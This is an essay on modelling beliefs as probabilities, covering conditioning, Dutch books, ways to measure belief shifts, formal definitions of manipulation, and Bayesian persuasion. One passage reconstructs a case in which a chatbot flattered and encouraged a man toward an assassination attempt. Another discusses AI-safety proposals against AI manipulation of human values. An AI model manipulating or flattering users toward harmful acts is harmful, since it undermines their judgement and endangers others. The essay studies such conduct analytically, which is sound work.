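# Beliefs as Probabilities of Propositions, and What This Implies about Manipulation

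## What does it mean to model beliefs as probabilities of propositions?

Formal epistemologists, the philosophers who study belief with mathematical models, usually model an agent's beliefs at a given moment as a function. The function assigns each proposition, meaning anything that is either true or false, a number from 0 to 1 called a credence. The credence is near 1 if the agent is confident that the proposition is true and near 0 if the agent is confident that it is false. The whole function, usually written P, is called the agent's credence function, and in this model it represents everything the agent believes at that moment. Statisticians, economists and roboticists use the same kind of function, mostly under the name "subjective probability".

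Choosing such a function means choosing a type for beliefs, roughly as a programmer chooses a type for a variable. The function takes propositions and returns numbers between 0 and 1. A belief state could instead be a list of the sentences an agent accepts, or a set of probability functions. The choice determines what a change of mind can consist of, and so what one person can do to another's beliefs. Suppose an estate agent raises a buyer's credence that a house is sound from 0.4 to 0.55. P represents the change and its exact size. A list of accepted sentences would probably stay the same, since the buyer accepted neither the claim nor its denial before or after the conversation.

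The term "credence function" for P avoids the ambiguity of "belief function", which some writers use. In Dempster–Shafer theory, "belief function" means a measure whose values need not add up the way probabilities do, and in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning from agent foundations, it means something different again.

### Worlds, propositions and the axioms

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, the received view is that a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A "world" here is a complete specification of whatever matters in the context, which need not be the complete history of a universe. For example, someone who wonders who will be the next mayor of Vienna need not distinguish worlds in which the mayor is left-handed from worlds in which the mayor is not.

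Nora is buying a house and wants to know whether its cellar floods (F) and whether a surveyor will report damp (D). The yes-or-no answers combine into four possible worlds. Her credence function assigns each world a probability, and the four probabilities add up to 1.

| | Surveyor reports damp (D) | No such report (not D) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellar floods (F) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Cellar stays dry (not F) | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
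| Total | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1 |

The proposition F is the set of the two worlds in the top row, so Nora's credence in F is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20.

Her numbers obey the probability axioms, which go back to Kolmogorov. Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, states them for credences like this:

- Non-negativity: P(X) is never below 0.
- Normality: P(X) = 1 for every tautology X.
- Finite additivity: if X and Y cannot both be true, P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y).

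An agent is coherent if its credences obey the axioms, and probabilism is the thesis that rational credences must do so. The axioms imply that P(not X) is always 1 − P(X), that if X entails Y, then Y gets at least as much credence as X, and that logically equivalent propositions get equal credence. The last of these matters most for manipulation.

It also follows that the credences in the single worlds determine all the others, a fact Carnap often used. One can form sixteen sets from Nora's four worlds, and the four numbers in the table determine her credence in each. But each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of worlds. Thirty questions produce more than a billion worlds, so no real agent stores its credence function as a table.

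### Conditioning and odds

When Nora learns something, P has to change. The standard rule is conditioning: on learning E, she sets her new credence in any proposition H to her old credence in H given E, which is

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is above 0.

Rescorla's *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* quotes an early statement of the rule from Frank Ramsey. Applying the rule to the table means deleting the column that the evidence rules out and rescaling the other so that it sums to 1. If the surveyor reports damp, Nora's credence that the cellar floods rises to 0.16 / 0.24, or two thirds. If he does not, it falls to 0.04 / 0.76, or about 0.05.

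The same rule has a second form that is often easier to think with. The odds on F are P(F) divided by P(not F), for Nora 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. Write out the rule once for F and once for not F, divide the one by the other, and the awkward term P(D) cancels:

new odds on F = old odds on F × P(D given F) / P(D given not F).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Nora thinks a surveyor reports damp with probability 0.8 if the cellar floods (0.16 / 0.20) and 0.1 if it stays dry (0.08 / 0.80), so the ratio is 8. Multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 4 by 8 gives odds of 2 to 1, which is again a credence of two thirds.

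The odds form separates the agent's prior odds from the effect of the evidence, and it shows where someone else can influence her belief. A person who arranges for Nora to receive a damp report does so through the last factor, the likelihood ratio. But the 0.8 and 0.1 in that ratio are her own opinions about how surveyors behave. If this surveyor works for a rival buyer and reports damp in every house he enters, the true ratio is 1 and his report is no evidence of damp. Nora, who doesn't know this, will still multiply her odds by 8, and she will have followed the rule correctly.

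A second damp report multiplies Nora's odds by another 8, to 16 to 1 (a credence of about 0.94), provided she takes the reports to be independent given the state of the cellar. Titelbaum illustrates this kind of independence with two newspapers that report the same baseball result. Each report makes the other more likely, but a reader who already knows who won learns nothing about one report from the other. If Nora knows that the second surveyor just copied the first, the second likelihood ratio is 1 and her credence stays at two thirds. An agent with credence 0 in F has odds of 0, and multiplying by any likelihood ratio leaves them at 0.

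The formula doesn't require E to be true. Many textbooks describe conditioning on what the agent "learns" or "observes", which suggests that E must be a fact. Rescorla argues against this requirement because people become certain of falsehoods all the time, and a norm for updating should cover those cases. His version is more useful for studying manipulation, because a forged survey that Nora fully believes changes her beliefs exactly as much as a real one would.

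New evidence often doesn't make a person certain of anything. Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of the rule handles this by averaging the credences the person would have under each possibility, weighted by how probable they now think each one is. If a bad telephone line leaves Nora only 90% sure that the surveyor said "damp", her new credence in F is 0.9 × 0.667 + 0.1 × 0.053, or about 0.61.

Rescorla's version of conditionalization applies only when an agent's new certainty produced all her other changes in credence, a condition that most statements of the rule omit. Rescorla uses a Jeffrey-style case to show why it is needed. Somebody has credence 1/4 that a vase is blue, 1/4 that it is green and 1/2 that it is neither. Her credence in another proposition, A, is 1/2 if the vase is green and 0 otherwise. New evidence then makes her certain that the vase is blue or green, and 99% confident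 that it is green. The strongest thing she has become certain of is "blue or green", and conditioning on that would give A a credence of 1/4. Jeffrey's rule gives 99/200, almost double, which is surely closer to what she should think. Conditioning on "blue or green" goes wrong because her certainty in it did not produce her 99% confidence in green.

His contrast cases are a bump on the head and a mind-altering pill. Either can also change an agent's credence function, and the model describes the result just as easily, since the agent has a function from propositions to numbers both before and after. But in these cases there is no E whose acceptance produced the change.

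### What the number measures

An older dispute concerns what in the agent these numbers represent. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of subjective probability, gave a behaviourist definition of an agent's credence in a proposition as the rate at which she would bet on it. Titelbaum notes that people's betting varies from one occasion to the next, so this definition fails to pick out a particular number. The definition is also a problem when discussing manipulation, because a bribe can change how someone bets, and we would not want to say that it had thereby changed her mind.

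Most theorists now treat a credence as a degree of confidence, a mental state that is related to betting but not defined by it. A rational agent with credence 0.2 in F will regard $0.20 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if F is true, but she will also be less confident of F than of a fair coin landing heads, and will plan accordingly. On this view, which Titelbaum shares, the number is part of the attitude, not part of the proposition the attitude is about. One can't simply convert credences into ordinary yes-or-no beliefs by setting a threshold. If the threshold is 0.95 and a fair lottery has a hundred tickets, the agent believes of each ticket that it will lose and also believes that one of them will win, so her beliefs can't all be true.

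A minority holds that a credence is an ordinary belief about a probability. Richard Holton accepts this view insofar as he accepts credences at all, and Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) defend a detailed version in *Belief about Probability*. On their view, Nora's credence of 0.2 in F is just the belief that F has a probability of 0.2, where "probability" means the degree to which a body of evidence supports F. In their example, a coin toss decides whether the next toss will use a double-headed or a double-tailed coin. Once the first coin has landed, the physical chance of heads on the next toss is 0 or 1, and people could have any level of confidence in heads, but the evidence of somebody who knows only the set-up supports heads to degree 1/2.

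Titelbaum objects that children can be more or less confident of things without having any concept of probability. *Why Credences Are Not Beliefs* (Jackson 2021) gives a neater argument. A mother hears her daughter describe a quarrel in a sentence about what he said that she said that she knows, and can only just understand it. She is moderately confident that the sentence is true, but putting "it is probable that" in front of it makes it, by hypothesis, too complex for her to understand. So she has the credence but cannot have the corresponding belief about probability. The assumption most open to doubt is that comprehension has such a sharp limit. Jackson concedes that the mother may not be a perfect example, but replies that the argument needs only one possible case.

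The mathematics is the same whether a credence is a belief about a probability or a degree of confidence, but the choice affects how we assess someone who has been deceived. Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that one should assess anybody's belief about a probability by one's own total evidence. An onlooker who knows that the surveyor was crooked should then say that Nora's belief that flooding is two-thirds likely is false, even though it was reasonable for her to hold it. If a credence is a degree of confidence, it can't be false, so the onlooker has to criticize the surveyor, or how far Nora's credence is from the truth.

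### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument that credences should obey the probability axioms uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states the argument's opening premise in two parts. First, an agent with credence p in X ought to pay p times the stake for a bet that returns the stake if X is true and nothing otherwise. Second, if she ought to pay one price for one bet and another price for a second, she ought to pay the sum for both together. This second part is sometimes called the Package Principle.

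Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. A bookmaker sells her one ticket that pays 1 if A is true and another that pays 1 if A is false, each for 0.60. She pays 1.20 in total, but exactly one ticket wins, so she gets back 1 and loses 0.20 whether or not A is true. If her credences were both 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from her for 0.80 and collect 1. He can guarantee himself a profit unless her two credences add up to 1.

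The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows case by case that the recipe also works for the other axioms. Suppose X and Y exclude each other, and the agent has credence 0.3 in each but 0.5 in "X or Y". The bookmaker sells her tickets on X and on Y for 0.30 each and buys from her a ticket on "X or Y" for 0.50. She owes him whatever she wins on her tickets, and since she paid 0.60 and received 0.50, she loses 0.10 whatever happens. Any violation of the axioms allows some set of bets that guarantees a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that if betting rates obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those rates guarantees a loss.

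The Dutch book argument has gaps as a proof that incoherence is irrational. The agent can decline to bet. The bookmaker could also reverse every bet and hand her a sure gain, so, as Alan Hájek observed, a parallel "Czech book" argument seems to support incoherence. He repairs the original argument by letting agents accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. The argument also depends on the Package Principle, and someone who would pay 0.60 for either ticket alone might refuse to pay 1.20 for the pair. The argument is probably strongest as Ramsey and de Finetti understood it, with the loss as a symptom of a kind of inconsistency. An agent who assigns 0.6 to a proposition and 0.6 to its negation has put a price of 1.20 on a pair of tickets that is certain to return 1.

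Even if one grants all of it, the argument gives no protection against manipulation. Coherence is a property of one credence function at one time. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with the observation, in 1967, that an agent who responds to new information by adopting some credence function other than the one conditioning would give is still safe from a Dutch book at her new betting rates, as long as the new function obeys the axioms. Suppose Nora has credence 0.2 in F on Monday, swallows a pill overnight, and wakes up with credence 0.99. On Monday her prices for F and not-F are 0.20 and 0.80, on Tuesday 0.99 and 0.01. Both pairs add up to 1, and no bookmaker who deals with her on only one of the two days can be sure of a profit. (One who knew about the pill could buy a ticket on F from her on Monday and sell it back on Tuesday, but he would be trading on the move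 from one function to the other, and each of them is coherent.)

### Sets of worlds or sentences

Coherence does rule out some ways of being moved, and which ones depends on what P takes as its input.

If propositions are sets of worlds, logically equivalent statements automatically get equal credence, because they express the same proposition. Suppose a surgeon can tell a patient either that ninety of the last hundred people to have the operation survived or that ten died. Everyone in the group either survived or died, so the two statements are true in exactly the same worlds and express one proposition. P assigns that proposition a single probability, so if the patient is an agent of this type, a change of wording alone cannot alter her credence in it. She may also condition on the fact that the surgeon chose the gloomier wording, since this is true in some worlds and false in others, but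 then she is responding to evidence about the surgeon.

In this model, proving a theorem, however surprising, changes no probabilities, just as rewording a proposition changes none. A theorem is true in every world, so as a proposition it is the set W of all worlds, and P(W) is 1 from the start. Conditioning on it gives any proposition H the probability P(H and W) / P(W), which equals P(H).

Sentences, by contrast, are strings of symbols in a formal language, and two different sentences can be true in the same worlds. If P is defined on sentences, it can assign different probabilities to two such sentences until the agent notices that they must have the same probability. Suppose that Nora holds raffle ticket 2047 and wins the prize if that number is prime. She sees no obvious factor, so she has credence 0.5 that she will win. A friend then points out that 23 × 89 = 2047, and her credence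 drops to 0. She has learned nothing about the raffle that did not already follow from what she knew. If P is defined on sets of worlds, this cannot happen, because "2047 is prime" is true in no world, and her credence in winning was already 0 before her friend spoke.

Which of these surprises a coherent agent can have depends on how we read the axiom that gives tautologies credence 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books distinguishes several readings. If the axiom covers only the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), an agent can satisfy it and still doubt that if b has a property then something has it. If it covers all logical truths, she can still doubt that nothing is both red and green all over. In either case she counts as coherent, yet a bettor who recognizes the truth she doubts can offer her bets on which she is certain to lose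 money. Coherence is therefore always relative to some logic. A proof can surprise a coherent agent only if it goes beyond that logic, and a rewording can surprise her only if it takes a stronger logic to show that the two wordings are equivalent.

One could close the gap between sentences and sets of worlds by requiring credence 1 in every necessary truth. Rewording a claim or proving a theorem would then never change the agent's credences. She would also be logically omniscient, meaning that she would recognize every logical consequence of everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of formal models of belief says that most of them assume this, and calls the requirement very strict. That description seems too mild, because in a rich enough language no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether it is a logical truth, and an omniscient agent would have to. It is also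 not obvious that omniscience is the right ideal. Somebody who has no idea whether a hard logical claim is true seems more reasonable with a credence of 0.5 in it than with full confidence that happens to be correct, although a credence of 0.5 exposes her to a sure loss if the claim is a logical truth.

Hacking in 1967, Garber in 1983 and more recently Pettigrew have proposed ways to relax the requirement that an agent be certain of every logical truth. An agent who follows one of these proposals can be unsure about arithmetic, but anyone who chooses which proofs she sees can then influence her beliefs, including by making a misleading selection.

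## What counts as an attack on an agent's credences?

The rival buyer who sends his own surveyor to Nora's house wants her to become confident enough that the cellar floods to withdraw her offer. An attack on credences is an act of this sort: another party chooses it in order to move an agent's credence in a target proposition in a chosen direction. The word implies no blame, and a friend who sets out to talk Nora out of a mistake is also attacking her credences. A full description has five parts:

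- the victim, who has a credence function P and a rule for updating it;
- the target proposition A;
- the acts open to the attacker, which may include saying nothing;
- the attacker's goal, which is either to move P(A) as far as possible or to push it past a particular value;
- the baseline, which is the credence the victim would have had in A otherwise.

The shift is the victim's credence in A after the act minus the baseline credence.

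How far the rival has to raise Nora's P(F) depends on her stakes. Suppose the house is worth $20,000 more to her than its price if the cellar stays dry, and $30,000 less if it floods. She should buy if 20,000 × P(not F) is greater than 30,000 × P(F), that is, when P(F) is below 0.4. At her present 0.2, she buys. The planted surveyor's report raises P(F) to two thirds, so she withdraws. The rival gains nothing by raising P(F) further once it is above 0.4, just as a prosecutor gains nothing by making a judge more confident than is needed to convict.

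An attacker can change an agent's credences, P, in several ways. He can select the evidence she sees, as a seller does by showing the cellar only in August. He can choose the order of the evidence, but an agent who conditions on all of it ends up with the same credences in any order, so this works only on people who forget, get tired or decide halfway through. He can change how she interprets evidence, which in the model means changing her likelihoods. If he convinces her that surveyors never miss damp, a clean report will reassure her more than it should. He can interfere with her memory or with the update itself, for instance by getting her drunk. Or he can add to her stock of propositions by mentioning something she had never considered, such as a plan to divert the river, which doesn't correspond to any set of her four worlds.

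### Measuring the shift

There are several reasonable ways to measure how far a credence has moved, and they disagree. The simplest is the difference between the new credence and the old one. Another is the change in log odds, the natural logarithm of P(A) / P(not A). A third is relative entropy, which for a move from p to q is

q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

| Move | Difference | Change in log odds | Relative entropy |
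|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.020 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.003 |
| 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.049 | 3.96 | 0.148 |
| 0.20 to 2/3 (Nora's damp report) | 0.47 | 2.08 | 0.511 |

The move from 0.50 to 0.60 is ten times as large as the move from 0.98 to 0.99 when measured by difference, but smaller when measured by log odds. The move from 0.001 to 0.05 is the largest in the table by log odds, but Nora's is the largest by relative entropy. One can also check only whether the credence crossed a threshold, but the result then depends on where the threshold is. For example, only the move from 0.98 to 0.99 crosses 0.985, and only the move from 0.001 to 0.05 crosses 0.01.

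The difference is the right measure if we care about prices, because it is how much the fair price of a $1 ticket on A changes. Log odds measure the strength of the evidence, since conditioning adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to them, whatever the agent believed before. If an attacker does the same amount of work to give Nora each of three independent damp reports, each report adds 2.08 to her log odds, but her credence goes up by 0.47, then 0.27, then 0.05.

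Relative entropy can also compare whole credence functions if we add up the corresponding terms for every world. When an agent conditions on E, the total is −ln P(E), so it depends only on how surprising the evidence was. If Nora sees a fair coin land heads, her credence function moves by ln 2, or 0.69, but her credence in F doesn't change. The total therefore measures how much an act disturbed her beliefs overall, but it is a poor measure of what the attacker achieved.

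In *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025) represent a conversation as a network of arguments with strengths between 0 and 1, and count a belief as changed when it crosses a fixed threshold in either direction. This definition works well when the attacker wants the victim to do something, but it fits less well with the paper's focus on gradual influence. If the threshold is 0.3, an attacker who moves somebody from 0.2 to 0.29 has changed nothing by this standard. The framework does keep the whole sequence of belief states, so an analyst can still see the belief approaching the threshold.

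### The baseline

The baseline for an attack has to be the credence the victim would have had without it, rather than the credence she had before it. Suppose Nora has booked an honest surveyor who would have reported damp, and the seller secretly cancels the appointment. Her credence in F stays at 0.2, but without the seller's interference it would now be two thirds and she would be looking for another house. Counterfactual baselines also have problems, however.

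Often nobody knows what the surveyor would have found, so the baseline has to be an average over the possible reports, and that average depends on whose probabilities one uses. Nora expects a damp report with probability 0.24, so she expects her credence after the survey to average 0.24 × 0.667 + 0.76 × 0.053, or 0.20, which is her starting credence. The seller knows that the cellar floods. If he agrees with her that surveyors detect this 80% of the time, he expects her credence to average 0.8 × 0.667 + 0.2 × 0.053, or 0.54. He therefore expects the cancellation to leave her credence in a truth 0.34 lower than it would have been, while Nora would have expected beforehand that it would make no difference on average.

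The calculation also fails when there is a second accomplice. If the seller's brother was ready to cancel the appointment in the seller's place, Nora's credence would have been 0.2 even without the seller's act, so the shift is zero. Protective acts, by contrast, can produce large shifts. If a neighbour burns a forged damp report before Nora reads it, her credence in F is 0.2 when it would otherwise have been two thirds. By the definition above, he has attacked her credence as effectively as the forger would have.

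Sometimes there is no inactive option to use as a baseline. A surgeon who gives a patient both the survival rate and the death rate, for example, has to put one of them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses this problem for nudges, the small non-coercive changes to how people encounter a choice that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler advocate. Some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing the more persuasive version can't be manipulative, because some influence was inevitable. The encyclopedia responds with the example of a man in a packed subway car who can't avoid bumping into people and uses the opportunity to bump a rival for a job out of the door. He isn't excused by the fact that he had to bump into someone.

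The reply seems right, but it doesn't provide a baseline for the surgeon's case. One candidate is what she would have said if she had not cared what the patient decided. But that baseline refers to her motives, which a description of the patient's credences doesn't include.

### Intent and concealment

A more basic reason motives matter is that the definition so far can count a flood warning as an attack on an agent's credences. If a warning on the radio moves Nora's credence to two thirds, the shift is as large as the one the planted surveyor produced, and the announcer also wanted to be believed, but hardly anyone would say that he manipulated her.

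Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, separate such cases with a formal logic of action, knowledge and belief ("BIAT" stands for bringing it about that something is so). They distinguish everything an agent's actions lead to from the effects the agent brings about deliberately. In their example, a man crashes his car for the insurance money and somebody dies. He deliberately brought about the crash but not the death. With this distinction they define four kinds of influence, here of an agent M on an agent V:

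- Manipulation: M deliberately brings it about that V does something and that V does not know M is deliberately bringing this about.
- Coercion: M deliberately brings it about that V deliberately does something and that V knows M is deliberately bringing this about. A robber makes sure his victim sees the gun.
- Persuasion: M deliberately brings it about that V believes something.
- Source concealment, a form of deception: M deliberately brings it about that V believes something and does not know M is deliberately bringing this about. Traders who spread rumours to move a share price do this.

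The definition of manipulation has variants, such as one for preventing an action and one for keeping V from believing in the influence rather than from knowing of it. All of them also require the concealment to be deliberate. An advertiser who uses subliminal images is a manipulator, but one whose customers happen not to notice his aim is not. Their longer article, *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* (2022), likewise requires both a deliberate use of the victim and a deliberate effort to conceal it.

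Of the four, source concealment is the closest to an attack on credences, but the logic doesn't represent how probable an agent finds each possible world. Leturc and Bonnet describe an online seller who invites a customer to trust him and to check everything for herself. She cannot tell a world in which he is building trust to make her buy from a world in which he isn't, so she doesn't know that he is influencing her. Even a customer who was 99% sure of the seller's scheme would not know of it in this logic, and the concealment would count as successful.

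Credences let us treat concealment as a matter of degree. Let I be the proposition that the rival sent the surveyor with orders to report damp whatever he finds. Concealment then means that Nora's credence in I, call it c, is low, and we can calculate how low it must be for the attack to succeed. Suppose she takes I to be independent of whether the cellar floods. A damp report now has probability c + 0.8 × (1 − c) if the cellar floods and c + 0.1 × (1 − c) if it stays dry. If c is 0, her credence in F after the report is 0.67, as before. It is 0.52 if c is 0.1, 0.29 if c is 0.5, and still 0.20 if c is 1. She withdraws above 0.4, so the attack succeeds only if c is below about 0.24. The report also makes her more suspicious, since a planted surveyor would report damp. If c is 0.1 before the report, her credence in I is 0.32 afterwards.

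This suggests that we can test how much an attack depends on concealment by comparing the victim's credence after the act with the credence she would have if she also learned the attacker's aim. When Nora learns that I is true, her credence falls from 0.67 back to 0.20, so the whole shift depended on her ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar idea from Alan Strudler, who holds that it is sufficient for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour only because the person is unaware of the chain.

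The result is different in an example by Moti Gorin, which the encyclopedia also describes. James will inherit a fortune when Jacques dies. He knows that Jacques believes in God and thinks life without God would not be worth living, so he gives Jacques rational arguments, which James considers correct, that God does not exist. Jacques is convinced and kills himself, as James had hoped. If the arguments are as good as James thinks, telling Jacques about the inheritance would not have weakened them, and Jacques's credence that God exists would have been the same. Gorin still calls this manipulation. If he is right, it is manipulation because of James's purpose, not because of anything James did to the relation between Jacques's credences and his evidence.

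Brännström and colleagues require intent and concealment in addition to a change of belief, but they define both differently. In their definition, a speaker intends the listener to believe a claim if the speaker believes now that the listener will believe it at the next step. This seems too weak. A doctor who sees that her patient is about to misunderstand a diagnosis has such a belief without intending the misunderstanding, and the logic of deliberate effects was built to separate such cases from intended effects. They say a speaker conceals an argument's bearing on a claim if the listener accepts every link in a chain from the argument to the claim but does not believe that the argument bears on the claim directly.

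They apply this to a real case, in which a chatbot encouraged a man who later tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. In their reconstruction, the man's belief that killing her is his purpose starts at a strength of 0.2. It rises to 0.8 when he accepts the chatbot's remark that this is wise, drops to 0.4 when he questions the remark, and returns to 0.8 after the chatbot compliments him on his training. With a threshold of 0.3 and stipulated beliefs for both parties, the dialogue counts as successful manipulation. They chose the numbers to illustrate the method rather than measuring them, and they also stipulate whether the chatbot had any intent.

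The usual objection to requiring concealment is that much manipulation is open. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing, and neither do adolescents who press a friend to smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises these cases against both accounts that require the influence to be hidden and accounts that require only the intention to be hidden. I is close to 1 in all of these cases, but they are mostly not attacks on credences. The parent is no more confident than before that the child needs a phone, and gives in because refusing has become more unpleasant. Concealment may therefore be a better condition on manipulating beliefs than on manipulation in general.

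Michael Klenk's account requires less of the manipulator. On his view, someone manipulates another person if he influences them without caring whether his method reveals reasons for what he wants them to think, feel or do. The natural counterpart for credences is that the speaker would have said the same thing whether or not A was true. The planted surveyor meets this condition whatever he thinks about the cellar, but the radio announcer doesn't, provided he broadcasts warnings only when the river is rising. James is a harder case for Klenk because James chose arguments he thought revealed real reasons.

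### Desires, and the line between counsel and manipulation

Much manipulation targets desires, which P does not contain. The encyclopedia's entry opens with ten tactics that a man named Irving might use to change a woman's plans. Exaggerating the advantages of his preferred option attacks her credences, as does making her doubt her own judgement. Charming her, or doing her a small favour so that she feels obliged, need not change how probable she thinks anything is. Robert Noggle accordingly defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation.

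This leaves out changes to an agent's utilities, as Nora's case shows. Suppose the rival tells her stories about flooded families until she dreads a flood as much as losing $100,000. She now buys only if P(F) is below 20,000 / 120,000, or about 0.17. Her credence is still 0.2, so she withdraws, even though every measure of the shift in P gives zero.

One could add a second function for what she values and describe attacks on it in the same way, with an act, a goal and a baseline. AI safety researchers have tried something like this, because they want AI systems that help people without manipulating them. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, discusses a stopgap that Max Harms proposed in 2024, which penalizes an AI for any difference between what a person values after it acts and what the person would have valued if it had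 done nothing. Harms acknowledged that this penalty would give the AI a reason to avoid even a conversation about the history of philosophy, which might change someone's values in ways the person would endorse on reflection, but he knew of no better formula.

Byrnes thought the flaw was worse than that, because plain facts also change what people want. Harms replied that we have to distinguish a person's ultimate values from their plans. If an AI tells someone that a shop is closed, it changes their plan to go there but not their values. Telling them intense stories about the suffering of pigs may change how much they care about pigs, which is what the penalty should prevent. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated the problem.

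News about the shop changes P, while the stories change Nora's values. A penalty only on changes to her values would therefore not penalize a forged survey, which leaves them as they were. Applying the same penalty to P would require the AI to withhold the news about the shop. Using what would happen if the AI did nothing as the baseline is tolerable for values only to the extent that people want their values left alone, and few people want their beliefs left alone.

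Byrnes also argues more generally that nobody has found a principled line between counsel and manipulation, and that there may not be one. He thinks people ordinarily call an action manipulated when they trace it to somebody else's free will rather than the agent's own. But every decision has earlier causes, including the agent's deepest desires, and the better one can predict a person, the harder it is to say where that person's own will begins. People also tend to choose the label based on whether they approve of the influence. Those who are good at influencing others, for example, call what they do inspiration or leadership.

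Byrnes looks for a better definition and finds a problem with each candidate. One is that counsel moves people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection, but such reflection may not have a definite result. Another requires the adviser to be indifferent to what the listener ends up believing or wanting. This would rule out an attacker's goal as defined above, and it is close to what many people mean by honest advice. He objects that it would also rule out good teaching, because somebody who explains a new and counterintuitive idea has to care whether the listener understands it, and will try one explanation after another until she does.

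One commenter answered that an adviser could aim for the listener to fully understand the evidence and leave the conclusion to her. That works reasonably well for credences, because someone can understand an argument without accepting its conclusion. Another pointed out that deception can be described without mentioning free will. One party says false or partly true things that predictably give another party incorrect beliefs, and the other then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first. Byrnes replied that his doubts do not rest on free will alone. I think the second commenter has the stronger argument about beliefs, because a belief can be incorrect regardless of how anybody feels about the conversation.

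Another commenter noted, though, that someone can steer a listener's actions by carefully selecting true statements, even while making her beliefs more accurate, so correctness is not enough to rule out an attack.

There is no comparable standard for preferences. One proposal in the same discussion is that an AI should be honest when it influences a person's predictions and get explicit consent before it changes the person's preferences. Consent is an imperfect safeguard, since people who agree to therapy or coaching sometimes conclude later that the therapist or coach manipulated them.

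Another commenter proposed looking at whether the outcome depends on the listener. A manipulator who wants everyone to choose pink ponies will adapt his arguments to each person, so an observer can predict the result without knowing anything about the person. The observer does need to know what the person is like to predict the result of good advice. This test resembles the condition that a speaker's message should depend on whether A is true, but it uses the listener's values instead of the facts. The commenter recognized that the test needs refinement, because good advice will sometimes lead different people to the same choice.

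Others thought a sharp line was unnecessary, because people can judge many cases well enough and could instruct an AI to report anything it does that they might regard as manipulation. The objection was that a capable enough manipulator would also influence their judgement. Someone who would have been appalled if told about the process beforehand might see nothing wrong with it afterwards.

A last reply is that a process of changing someone's mind is legitimate if she would, beforehand, defer to the opinions it would leave her with. This draws on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that an agent should defer to the opinions she expects to have later. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would want more of it afterwards, because they do not regard that change of mind as legitimate. They could refuse a conversation with a manipulator on the same grounds. The commenter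 who proposed this admits that "legitimate" is so far only a convenient term, and expects an account of which processes are legitimate to be as complicated as human values.

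## How far can a persuader move a listener who knows how the signal works?

Nora's credence that the cellar floods was 0.20, and she expected it to be 0.20 on average after an honest survey. The same holds for every survey, test or interview whose workings she knows. Economists call any such procedure a signal, and describe it by the probability of each result if the target proposition A is true and if A is false.

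Suppose a signal has n possible results, E1 to En, and exactly one of them will occur. By the law of total probability,

P(A) = P(A given E1) × P(E1) + ... + P(A given En) × P(En).

An agent who conditions will have credence P(A given E1) if she sees E1, and likewise for the other results. The right-hand side is therefore the average of her possible later credences (her posteriors), weighted by how probable she now thinks each is. The left-hand side is her present credence (her prior). This equality is called the expected-posterior rule.

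The rule means that a signal can't raise a listener's credence on average, as judged by her own prior, if she knows how the signal works. A persuader can give Nora a 90% chance of moving from 0.20 to 0.22, but only if she has a 10% chance of falling to 0.02. He can't give her a 95% chance of reaching 0.22, because 0.95 × 0.22 is more than 0.20.

Somebody who knows whether A is true will expect a different average. By Bayes' rule, a result that leads to posterior q is q/p times as probable given A as overall, where p is the prior. If v is the variance of the posterior, the average posterior is p + v/p when A is true and p − v/(1 − p) when A is false. For Nora's survey v is about 0.069, which gives the seller's figure of 0.54 if the cellar floods, and 0.11 if it doesn't. So if a persuader knows that A is false and his listener understands his signal, he should expect any informative signal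 to lower her credence on average.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Many persuaders want the listener to do something and don't care about her average credence. She will act once her credence passes some threshold. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses this to show that a persuader can gain a great deal from a perfectly rational listener who knows how the signal works.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a judge who must convict or acquit a defendant. She gets utility 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 if she convicts and 0 if she acquits, whatever the truth. Both start with credence 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. The judge knows what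 he chose, and he must by law report the full outcome.

If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he chooses an investigation that reveals whether the defendant is guilty, she convicts only the guilty, who are 30% of defendants. His best investigation always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the investigation incriminates all of them. It also incriminates 3/7 of the 70 innocent ones, or 30 more. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that half of the 60 incriminating reports concern innocent people, so she has credence 0.5 in guilt each time. She convicts all 60 and acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

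When her credence is exactly 0.5, she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor wants. This assumption matters little. If the investigation incriminates innocent defendants with probability 0.42 instead of 3/7, her credence after an incriminating report is 0.505, so she strictly prefers to convict, and she convicts 59.4% of the time.

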